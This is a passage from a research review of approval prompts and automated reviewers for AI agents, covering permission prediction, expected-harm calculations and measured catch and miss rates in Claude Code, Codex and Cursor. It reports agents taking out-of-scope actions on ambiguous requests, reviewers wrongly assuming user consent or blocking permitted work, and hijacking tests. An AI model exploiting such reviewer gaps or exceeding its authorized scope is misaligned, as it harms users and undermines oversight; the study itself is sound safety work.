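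The share of refusals that fall on bad actions depends heavily on how common those actions are. In Yan's experiment, bad actions made up 39% of the prompts, and 142 of the group's 164 refusals (87%) fell on them. If the same people reviewed 10,000 prompts of which only 100 were bad, and judged them equally well, they would refuse about 60 of the bad actions and 584 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 9% of their refusals would then fall on bad actions. Anyone who collects refusals from real use should therefore expect many of them to concern harmless actions.

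Participants could not easily have noticed their own mistakes. All three of Yan's groups reported a high sense of control, even though some blocked more overreach than others.

### What research on risk perception predicts

In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how often various causes of death occurred in the United States. People overestimated rare causes and dramatic, well-publicized ones such as homicide, and underestimated common causes and less dramatic ones such as diabetes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many.

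Deletion does not stand out among the actions people refuse. It would if agents' actions followed the same pattern, because people would refuse most often where they had heard alarming stories, such as those about lost databases. Yan's participants refused to let the agent delete a timesheet exactly as often as they refused to let it read private messages. Salerno and colleagues' practitioners ruled out access to sensitive data far more often than deletion, and knowing of incidents did not make Wu and colleagues' developers more careful. However, Yan's participants may never have heard of an agent deleting a database, and an old timesheet is a poor test of that fear.

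Lichtenstein and colleagues used official statistics to show that people's estimates of deaths were wrong. No such statistics exist for the harm agents cause. Until researchers count the harm from each kind of action, nobody can tell whether a reviewer who refuses every deletion and allows every email is overreacting to the news or judging the risks correctly.

Slovic's 1987 *Science* article *Perception of Risk* explained why the public fears some dangers more than their death tolls would suggest. People worry more about a risk when it seems dreadful (uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic or unfairly distributed) and when it is new, invisible or slow to take effect. In one comparison, members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

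Yan's results fit this account in one respect. People most often refused the public post, which is also the action whose consequences the user can control least, since any number of strangers may read and copy it. But only five more people refused the post than refused to let the agent read private messages. The account also suggests that people accept more risk when they feel in control. The results don't clearly support this as the reason people who wrote standing rules later approved so much, because their ratings of control did not differ reliably from the other groups'.

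The closest earlier parallel to a ranking of agents' actions is a 2012 survey by Adrienne Porter Felt, Serge Egelman and David Wagner, which asked 3,115 smartphone users how upset they would be if an app did each of 99 things without permission. Permanently disabling the phone and running up charges for premium calls ranked near the top, while making the phone vibrate ranked near the bottom. In Yan's experiment, people refused the two purchases, the permanent deletion and the two intrusions on privacy at almost the same rate. If refusals had followed the survey's order, people would have refused the purchases and the deletion most often.

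The two studies may not conflict. Felt and colleagues described harms that had already happened, so people only had to say how bad they were. A reviewer has to work out from a request whether any harm will follow. Yan's purchases were also small, and a $12 policy is much less upsetting than a large phone bill. Designers could use a ranking like Felt and colleagues' to choose which consequences to mention in a prompt, but not to predict whether people will recognize those consequences in an unexplained command.

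Experts' rankings of risks closely followed expected deaths, while other people also considered whether a risk was voluntary, fair and controllable. Slovic regarded these concerns as legitimate. Similarly, a user who refuses to let an agent read private messages has a good reason to object, even though they might lose nothing if it did read them. A comparison based only on measurable damage would count that refusal as a false alarm.

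## Predicting what a user would approve

People withhold actions for different reasons. An agent can respect those reasons by asking before every action, but then it interrupts constantly. Researchers have therefore tried to predict a user's answers from earlier ones, much as Huq and colleagues tried to predict when people would interrupt a web agent. With good enough predictions, an agent could ask only when it was unsure of the answer.

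### Learning from similar users

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* built a permission assistant from participants' answers about sharing data. The researchers recruited 205 people and dropped two with invalid responses. The questions came from a pool of 65 requests, such as retrieving last year's tax details, across eight areas of life. The researchers determined which data each request needed.

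For data that the tools needed, people chose "always share" 55.6% of the time in entertainment but only 22.2% in finance. Older participants chose it less often, and people who used AI more shared more. Many people were consistent within a domain. About 85% allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, and about 85% did so in smart-home control, but only 32% to 44% did so in shopping, finance or travel. Among pairs of people who answered the same requests, 69.7% made similar choices for at least 60% of the data types.

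Participants were also less willing to share data when the agent mistakenly asked for data it did not need. The percentage who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%, and the percentage who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. The researchers conclude that mistakes make people less willing to grant permission. But participants had good reason to refuse the unnecessary data, so the change does not prove that they trusted the agent less with anything else.

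The assistant makes a prediction in four steps:

1. It collects the user's past decisions, each with the request, the tool, the type of data and the answer. It adds the user's age group, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy.
2. A separate program looks for people who have answered similarly. This is collaborative filtering, a common method for recommending products. The program gives each user and each request a list of numbers, and combines the two lists into a score for how likely the user is to share the data.
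3. The program's most reliable predictions, which cover 35.0% of requests, go into the prompt of a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Including the less reliable ones lowered accuracy.
4. The language model predicts "allow" or "deny" and states its confidence. The assistant can then act on confident predictions and ask the user about the rest.

The researchers tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, hiding each decision from the assistant before predicting it.

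| What the assistant used | Accuracy | Requests covered |
|---|---|---|
| No past decisions by this user | 66.9% | All |
| Decisions from one to four requests | 77.7% | All |
| All available decisions | 85.1% | All |
| All available decisions, confident predictions only | 94.4% | 25.9% |
| For comparison: "allow" every time | 69.3% | All |

Without any history, the assistant was less accurate than a program that always answers "allow", which would have been right on the 5,244 of 7,563 requests that people had allowed. But the assistant was safer, because that program would have shared everything people wanted to withhold, while the assistant would have shared 30.6% of it without history and 15.2% with full history.

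Predictions were worst for some of the data people worry about most. For payment details, accuracy was 59.1%, and the assistant would have refused 87.5% of the requests users allowed. It also did badly for people whose answers varied. One participant shared data freely for travel and health but usually refused for shopping and finance, and the assistant predicted only 49.0% of that person's answers correctly.

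A more basic limitation is that the test included only "always share" and "never share" answers. For data that the tools needed, about 55% of all answers were a "yes" or "no" with a request to be asked again next time, and the test left these out. It therefore measures how well the assistant separates permission from refusal, but not whether it can recognize a user who would say yes and still wants to be asked. A designer needs to know both to set default autonomy.

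### Learning from approvals during work

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present a coding agent of the same name that learns from a developer's decisions as they work together. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Hedwig first compares each proposed action with hard constraints. For example, if the developer has banned changes to the settings of a live system, approvals elsewhere cannot override the ban. Hedwig then calculates a score from 13 features of the action. These include the size of the change, how much else it could affect, how risky that type of change is, whether it involves security, earlier approvals and refusals, past test failures and the model's confidence, but not whether the action can be reversed.

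The calculation is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a number between 0 and 1:

*z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃*

*score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

Each *x* is the value of a feature, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a starting value. The score is roughly the estimated chance that the developer would approve. The regression is "online", meaning that it adjusts the weights after every decision. In the standard method, each weight changes as follows:

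*new w = old w + r × (answer − score) × x*

The answer is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and *r* sets how fast the system learns.

The score leads to one of three outcomes. In the demonstration, actions above 0.90 ran and appeared only in a summary at the end of the session. Actions between 0.20 and 0.90 also ran, but Hedwig marked them for the developer to inspect afterwards. Hedwig prompted the developer for approval only when an action scored below 0.20. An action could run, then, with an estimated chance of approval of only one in four. That may be acceptable for an edit that version control can undo, but it would be a poor rule for sending an email.

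This example uses invented numbers to show how a score changes. Suppose an agent wants to edit a shared file, the score starts at 0.10, and *r* is 0.3. For simplicity, only one weight changes, and its feature always equals 1.

| Developer's decision | Score before | Answer minus score | Score after | Next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 0.100 | +0.900 | 0.127 | The agent asks |
| Approves | 0.127 | +0.873 | 0.159 | The agent asks |
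| Approves | 0.159 | +0.841 | 0.195 | The agent asks |
| Approves | 0.195 | +0.805 | 0.236 | The edit runs, marked for inspection |
| Finds the next edit afterwards and rejects it | 0.236 | −0.236 | 0.224 | The edit still runs |

The last approval raised the score by about 0.04, but the refusal lowered it by only about 0.01. The formula adjusts most when an answer is unexpected, and at a score of 0.236 a refusal is expected. The developer would have to reject four edits in total to bring the prompt back. Hedwig also uses the number of earlier refusals as a feature, so its score would probably fall faster than this.

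Shukla and colleagues ran the main test with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, rather than real ones. They created 20 past decisions for each and trained Hedwig on them three times. They gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Both agents then did two small programming tasks involving 11 file-writing operations. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which operations each developer would have wanted to review.

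| Invented developer | Reviews wanted | Hedwig | Claude Code with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Asked 6 times, including all 4 | Asked 2 times, both wanted |
| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 times | Did not ask |

Hedwig showed the cautious developer everything they wanted to see, but it interrupted the permissive one unnecessarily. These results come from one run and 11 operations, with a model as judge, so they show that the method can work but don't show how often it would.

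The learned weights can also be hard to interpret, and a developer who inspected them could easily draw the wrong conclusion. In a separate exercise, a cautious invented developer refused changes to a program's interfaces and data structure, which Hedwig rates as risky. Yet the weight on risky changes moved slightly towards automatic approval. Other weights may have compensated, since the weight on earlier refusals moved towards asking for approval.

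*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of systems that decide when to involve people, describes a similar trade-off. Rules are easy to inspect but can fail when conditions change, while almost none of the work it covers directly addresses what a learned policy should be allowed to do. Hedwig's hard constraints solve this only for boundaries a developer thought to write down.

### Learning from a written statement

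A system can ask people to describe their preferences instead of collecting many decisions from them. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tested this with permissions for phone apps. Their 307 participants in the US and UK spent a median of about eight minutes writing a statement about what they were willing to share. The participants then made 14,682 decisions about whether apps could use data and features such as their location, camera or contacts. Language models decided the same cases with and without the statements.

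The statements raised GPT-4o's average agreement with individual users from 66.5% to 70.4%. Agreement rose by as much as 55 percentage points for some people and fell by as much as 33 for others. It rose most for people with strong views, such as one who wrote that they grant every permission an app requests. Some of the people for whom it fell had written a strict statement and then allowed most requests, or had written a permissive one and then denied most.

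Adding eight of each person's past decisions lowered agreement by about one point and made the model more cautious. It was less likely to allow what the user had refused, but more likely to refuse what the user had allowed. A few examples had helped the permission assistant much more, perhaps because it started with no statement and its test left out the answers that asked for another prompt.

Groschupp and colleagues also showed participants some of the model's decisions, with its reasons, and asked them to reconsider their own. Participants had disagreed with the model in 611 of these cases, and on reconsidering they preferred its choice in 48.6% of them. They sided with the model 59.8% of the time when it had refused a request they had allowed, but only 27.3% of the time when it had allowed a request they had refused.

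People seem easier to persuade towards caution, which suggests that some of their first answers were careless. But they read the model's reasons before judging, so the result doesn't show whether they made better decisions or were just swayed by the explanations. An agent that persuades users to allow actions they had refused would also be more worrying than one that persuades them to withdraw approval.

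The study recommends requiring more confidence to allow a request than to refuse one. In one configuration, GPT-4o had to be fully confident to allow a request but only 50% confident to refuse it. It decided 64.3% of cases automatically and never allowed anything the user had refused, but 30% of its decisions blocked something the user had allowed. Other figures in the study imply that the model refused about 65% of all requests, so nearly all of its automatic decisions must have been refusals. The user would still have had to answer almost every request the model would otherwise have allowed.

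### From "approved before" to "wants this unasked"

All three systems predict the user's decision. An agent that uses the prediction to skip an approval prompt also assumes that the user would not mind being left out, and approval records are weak evidence for that.

Users approve some requests out of habit. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. A system that learns from these clicks would treat inattention as trust. Its predictions could still be very accurate, because the user probably would have clicked "allow" again. Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of prompts, so a program that always predicted approval would be right more than 90% of the time without stopping any actions.

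Users who approve actions deliberately may still want the agent to keep asking. In the same survey, 22.4% of practitioners refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Someone who has read and approved 50 emails may value the chance to read the next one.

Records of a user's answers cover only the actions that reached a prompt. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes Conleash, a program that can go beyond those actions by looking for the smallest set of rules that explains the answers. If a user chooses "always allow" for reading two files in a project, Conleash can merge the answers into permission to read the whole folder. The user then sees fewer prompts, but the folder may also contain a password file that the user never had the chance to refuse access to.

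Skipping prompts also removes evidence that could correct the system. Once a score passes Hedwig's lower threshold, Hedwig records an objection only if the developer later finds and rejects the edit. Without a rejection, the record is the same whether the developer is satisfied with the edit or has not noticed it.

Refusals are rarer than approvals, and a system can easily misinterpret one. A user who stops an email to a client may object to the attachment, the recipient, the timing or the agent writing to clients at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools record whether a refusal covers one action or a whole approach. Without that record, a system must guess, and will either keep proposing things the user has ruled out or stop doing things the user wanted.

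Even a perfect prediction of the user's answer can be unsafe. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 90% of participants shared data the task did not need in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. An assistant that copied them exactly would have shared it too. Groschupp and colleagues included six requests that an app had no good reason to make at that moment. Participants refused these 55% of the time, while the personalized GPT-4o refused them 86.5% of the time. But personalization did not always help. On the same requests, a Mistral model allowed access that the user had refused in 4.4% of cases without the user's statement and 8.8% with it.

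*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent fitted too closely to one person can amplify that person's biases or give others a way to manipulate them. An agent can reasonably respect a user's choice to knowingly accept some risks, but a record of approvals cannot show whether the user understood those risks.

### Confirming and revising what an agent has learned

A direct remedy is to let the system learn but require the user to confirm any new permission. In the mathematical framework of *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), feedback changes the agent's estimate of what the user wants but not what the agent may do. If the agent lacks permission, it may still ask for it. After ten approved rides to the airport, for example, it could propose a rule for booking them instead of starting to book them unasked. Many users might decline, since most of the standing rules in Yan's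 experiment were "ask".

The proposal has to show what the rule covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that choice would allow. Masaoka's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* describes another Claude Code feature, which searches past sessions for read-only commands and adds them to the list that needs no approval. A long list of commands may be harder to judge than a single command.

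Confirmation can fail even when the rule is simple. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Tonni, 2026) asked 20 people to choose when an assistant could reuse the fact that they had bought a desk for a temporary workspace. Each saw one use that their rule allowed and one that it blocked, then predicted what the rule would do in two other cases. Ten got at least one prediction wrong or were unsure, and none of those ten said the results matched what they wanted. The participants were the researchers' friends and classmates and answered quickly, so the exact share is unreliable.

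The blocked example was useless because every rule on offer would have blocked it. Of the 39 pairs of examples that could have illustrated one common rule, 36 had the same flaw. Tonni recommends examples that some plausible rules allow and others block. A user would learn nothing about the agent's rule for airport rides from "I will not buy you a car." "I would also book a $120 ride to an airport in another city" would show whether the agent had learned too broad a rule. Three well-chosen examples were enough to identify any one of six possible rules for the desk, but nobody has tested whether such examples help people choose better.

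Learned permissions can also expire, so the user has to decide again. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a permission system in which "allow this session" stops repeated prompts without widening the original limits, such as which files the agent may use. Claude Code's approvals for editing files also end with the session, but its "don't ask again" rules for shell commands are permanent, even though a command can do far more damage than an edit.

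Expiry matters partly because agents are bad at noticing that a preference has changed. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents with four simulated users, each over 99 sessions spanning four months. The agents had to learn preferences from the users' reactions, including when to confirm an action and when to proceed alone, and each user changed five preferences during the test. Agents that searched their records for relevant memories did no better than agents with no memory. Agents that kept notes in files did better, but they applied preferences in the wrong contexts, as if permission to send work emails also covered messages to family. All of them struggled when preferences changed. An expired permission would at least make the agent ask again, though the user would have to answer another prompt.

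A system can also give refusals more weight than approvals. In the earlier example, the refusal lowered the score from 0.236 to 0.224, and the edits kept running. If the system had weighted that refusal five times as heavily, the score would have fallen to 0.178 and the prompt would have returned. This makes sense when a wrong approval does more harm than an unnecessary question, and when users approve many actions out of habit. If the weight is too high, the system would prompt users so often that they would stop reading the prompts.

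A user who corrects the recipient of an email and then sends it has approved the message but rejected the agent's choice of recipient. Recording this edit as a plain approval would teach the system that its choice was fine. Hedwig stores corrections as short notes and retrieves them for related tasks, which preserves more of the user's reason than a number does. Claude Code lets users attach a comment when they refuse an action, so they can say whether they object to the command or to the whole plan.

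Written reasons may make a system more careful without making it much better at predicting what users would approve. Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o specific comments that 71 participants had written about its decisions. The model's agreement with users rose by only 1.0 percentage point. Cases where it allowed what a user had refused fell by 6.6 points, but cases where it refused what a user had allowed rose by 5.6 points.

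## Setting defaults by expected harm

An agent that can predict a user's answer still has to decide whether to ask. A prompt takes up the user's attention, so it is worth showing only if it prevents enough harm. The harm it prevents depends on how likely the action is to do harm, how large the loss would be, and how likely the user is to stop it.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut estimated the chance that a user wanted help with a message, then did nothing, asked or went ahead. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their likelihood.

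Suppose, as an invented example, that going ahead is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.5 if the user wants help and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.8. The program should then do nothing when the chance that the user wants help is below 33%, ask when it is between 33% and 89%, and go ahead when it is above 89%. If the user is busy and asking is worth only 0.8 and 0.7, the range for asking shrinks to between 50% and 78%.

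LookOut's mistakes were cheap, since a wrong guess usually meant an unwanted question or calendar window. Agents can do far more damage, and reviewers often approve damaging actions, so a rule for agents also needs the catch rate. It uses six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is harmful
- *L*, the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- *h*, the reviewer's catch rate
- *k*, the cost of interrupting the reviewer
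- *f*, the chance that the reviewer refuses a good action
- *B*, the cost of refusing a good action

Without a prompt, the expected cost is *p × L*. With a prompt, the user pays for the interruption, for the harm the reviewer misses and for the good actions the reviewer refuses:

*k + p × (1 − h) × L + (1 − p) × f × B*

The prompt is worth showing when it makes the total cost smaller, which simplifies to:

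*p × h × L > k + (1 − p) × f × B*

The example action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 loss. The attentive reviewer in the table catches 60% of bad actions, like Yan's participants who saw every prompt, and refuses 5.9% of good ones. The inattentive reviewer catches 13.6% of bad actions, like Anthropic's paid testers, and refuses 3% of good ones, a rate again borrowed from ordinary Claude Code users. Each refusal of a good action costs $1, and reading the prompt takes six seconds of time worth $60 an hour.

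| | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a prompt | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Expected loss the prompt prevents | $0.30 | $0.07 |
| Cost of interrupting | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Expected cost of refusing good actions | $0.06 | $0.03 |
| Net value of the prompt | +$0.14 | −$0.06 |

At these odds, the prompt is worth showing to the attentive reviewer if the possible loss is above about $265, and to the inattentive reviewer only if it is above about $956.

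If the inattentive reviewer's agent acts without asking, the expected loss is still $0.50, so a designer who removes the prompt should look for another way to reduce it, such as delayed deletion or an automated check.

Reading time matters too. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a typical decision on a conventional prompt took 16 seconds. An interruption of that length costs $0.27, so the prompt is no longer worth showing, even to the attentive reviewer.

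Earlier prompts can also make later ones less useful. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. Suppose an action has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $5,000 loss. A prompt for this action would prevent an average loss of $8.50 at the higher rate and $2.50 at the lower one. If repetition caused the decline, 50 routine prompts reduce the expected savings from this prompt by $6, or 12 cents per routine prompt, which is slightly more than the cost of the time spent reading each one.

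### What a clean record proves

A designer may want to remove a prompt because the action has never caused harm. If each run has the same chance *p* of doing harm, the chance of *n* harmless runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the harm rate, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit the formula to Hanley in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

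| Harmless runs, with no harmful ones | Upper bound on the harm rate | Expected loss at that rate, if harm costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $15.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $1.50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $0.50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $0.05 |

Fifty emails without a mistake are thus compatible with a harm rate of up to 6%.

A clean record is almost useless for judging rare, severe actions. Suppose changing a production database could cause a $100,000 loss. With the attentive reviewer, the prompt is worth its cost unless the chance of harm is below about 1 in 380,000. Showing that the chance is that low would take about 1.1 million harmless changes, or more than 150 years at 20 changes a day. A designer can instead make such an action safe enough to run unasked by limiting the loss, for example with backups the agent cannot reach.

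The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 scenarios, with ten attempts in each to hijack an agent through the content it read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models under automated review. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. But if an attack that fails once tends to fail every time, the test is closer to 72 independent attempts, and the bound is about 4%.

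A record can also show no harm because nobody checked thoroughly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study's researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long. A day without complaints about an agent's emails is little evidence that they were harmless if a client would take months to discover a leaked figure.

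The upper bound is also a poor estimate of *p* for the prompt rule. If an agent had safely read 100 weather forecasts, the bound would put its harm rate at 3%, and the rule would call for a prompt before the next one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in decisions out of caution may backfire. It recommends using all the available information, which here would include what harm reading a weather forecast could cause.

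### Automated review in three products

An automated reviewer can check actions that would not justify interrupting a person. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all offer one. The table shows how each divides the decisions when automated review is on.

| Product | Runs without review | Goes to the reviewing model | Goes to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reading files, editing files in the project, and actions the user's narrow rules allow | Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests | Actions under an "ask" rule, and further actions after repeated blocks |
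| Codex | Anything the sandbox permits | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as network access | Cases where the agent finds no safer way to continue |
| Cursor | Calls on the user's list of allowed actions, and commands that can run in a sandbox | Other shell commands, connected tools and web requests | Blocked actions that the agent still considers sensible |

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what Claude Code's reviewer blocks by default, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outside services, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

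Users can override many of these blocks by asking for the exact action. According to Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites the history on a shared server, but "clean up the repo" does not. A few rules, such as the one against leaking data, apply whatever the user says. Claude Code suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one for all Python commands, while automated review is on.

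The reviewer will also enforce a limit the user states in conversation, such as waiting for a review before deploying. But compaction can remove the message that set the limit, as may have happened to Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic left these out so that neither a persuasive agent nor hostile text in a file could influence the decision. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer sees tool results and can run read-only checks. It is designed to stop leaks, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings and actions that risk irreversible damage. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

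Cursor's reviewer can open files before deciding, since a command that runs a script may not show what the script does. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that the reviewer is more lenient when less is at stake. Cursor now turns automated review on for new users, while OpenAI still leaves it off by default in Codex. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that, on every plan, interactive terminal sessions now start with automated review turned on.

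Some users still reserve actions that are hard to take back for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who configured Claude Code not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto who checks every tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. Anthropic published both accounts as success stories, so they don't show how common such limits are.

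### How often automated reviewers block and miss

The companies' figures measure different things, so they do not rank the products.

| Product and test | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Claude Code, 52 real cases of overreach | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,053 planted dangerous commands | Caught 89% |
| Codex, snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI | Reviewed 720, denied 7, passed 3 to the user |
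| Codex, invented cases of overreach | Caught 90.3% |
| Cursor, actions sent to the reviewer | Blocked about 4% |
| Cursor, all chats with automated review | Interrupted about 7% at least once |

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report the Codex figures in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720 reviewed actions, and automated review avoided 717 of those interruptions. The other 9,280 actions ran inside the sandbox, where neither mode asks for approval. Cursor's 4% and Codex's 1% (7 of 720) are shares of the actions that reached a reviewer, and each product sends its reviewer a different mix of actions.

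The first two Claude Code figures come from the version Anthropic launched in early 2026. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it found that the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) without mentioning a force-push.

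The planted-command study also shows that a person might add little to an automated reviewer. The reviewer stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. Human testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers had seen the commands among routine prompts, and a person who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better.

### Ambiguous requests

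Automated reviewers do much worse when the user has not said exactly what the agent may change. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code in April with AmPermBench, 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services, clean up files or delete branches. Each request has a reference answer that defines which targets the agent may change.

Claude Code let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond this scope, partly because its reviewer does not check file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the changes. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did check, it missed 70.3% of those outside the scope and blocked 31.9% of those within it.

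In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code. They also resubmitted the recorded actions to the reviewers, with and without a statement of the permitted scope. For example, the statement allowed the agent to delete only artifacts (files produced by earlier work) that belonged to one user and one project.

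| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed during the tasks | 54% | 93% | 80% |
| Missed on resubmission, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Missed on resubmission, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Permitted actions blocked, scope stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

These miss rates are consistent with the 89% catch rate because the tests differ. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands. In AmPermBench, an agent might follow a request to delete old artifacts when some of them belong to a colleague. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the November test, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' results. The reviewers had to guess these rules, and they blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones.

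The effect of the version is less clear. The closest comparison for Claude Code is between miss rates of 70.3% in April and 54% in November, because both cover only actions its reviewer checked. But the November rate is based on 24 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 72%. The reviewer was also inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

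Stronger reviewing models did not solve the problem. With one, Codex missed 82 of 84 actions, up from 77. Claude Code missed 1 of 24, down from 10, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the detailed second stage of the review, and Claude Code blocks any action that has no verdict. Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of a separate set of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

Stating the scope also changed what the agents proposed. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. These are probably the best results scope statements could achieve, because Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the reference answers, whereas a real user may forget a rule or describe it badly.

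### Consequence, scope or the individual user

A default can depend on what an action would do, on whether it fits the task, or on what this user has approved before. The table applies each of these to the work trip, on the assumption that the ride can be canceled for free and that the user has often approved rides and emails but has no record of decisions on insurance or deletion.

| Action | Default based on consequence | Default based on scope | Default based on this user's record |
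|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Book the ride | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Email the host | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Add $12 insurance | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Permanently delete old files | Asks | Asks | Asks |

Consequence-based defaults target serious harm directly, but they depend on knowing what an action will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a program called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace to observe its effects. A model compares those effects with the user's task, and Caper keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Caper can therefore detect when a command meant to remove temporary build files would delete a project's source code, even if the same command would delete only the temporary files in another project.

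On 682 risky tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six other systems. When the harm was hidden inside a tool, the rates were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless tool. But it cannot take back an email or a payment, so it disables outside network access during the trial run. It therefore suits local files much better than messages or purchases.

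A default based only on consequence would also allow low-stakes actions that people object to, such as the insurance, which most of Yan's participants refused when they saw every prompt. Scope-based defaults, such as a spending mandate that limits a purchase to named items and merchants, handle these actions better. But somebody has to state the scope, and most people who wrote standing rules in Yan's experiment chose "ask".

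Defaults based on the user's record account for large differences between people. But learned approval models can misclassify habit as consent, and they have the least data on rare actions, which may be the most harmful. For example, 200 approved emails don't show whether a user would approve deleting a database.

These approaches work best together, as long as a good result on one does not override a warning from another. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Codex's reviewer correctly rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually citing reasons such as reversibility or small scale.

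It is safer to ask for approval whenever an action's consequences or its scope give a reason to. On the trip, the user would see prompts for the email, the insurance and the deletion. The system could then use the user's record to remove prompts for actions that fit the task and are easy to undo, but not for permanent deletion. An organization can also limit what any record or setting allows, as Microsoft does for an agent that maintains online services. Each incident plan or scheduled task has its own setting, but none can exceed a general limit, which requires review by default.

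### What approval records can tell designers

Records of partial approval are useful for finding needless prompts. If users approve 9,990 of 10,000 requests to run a project's tests, and each takes five seconds, the prompt uses almost 14 hours of their time. Before removing it, the designer should check separately that the action is easy to undo, because users would also approve most requests if they had stopped reading them. For Codex, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox when too many routine actions need review, for example by adding a narrow rule for one test command.

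Designers can also use the records to find actions that users disagree about. In the study of data permissions, about half of users shared account credentials and half refused, so any single default would be wrong for many people. The designer could ask each user once and save the answer as a rule that the user can change. Frequent edits to one field, such as an email's recipient, suggest that the agent fills it in badly, even if users eventually approve the action.

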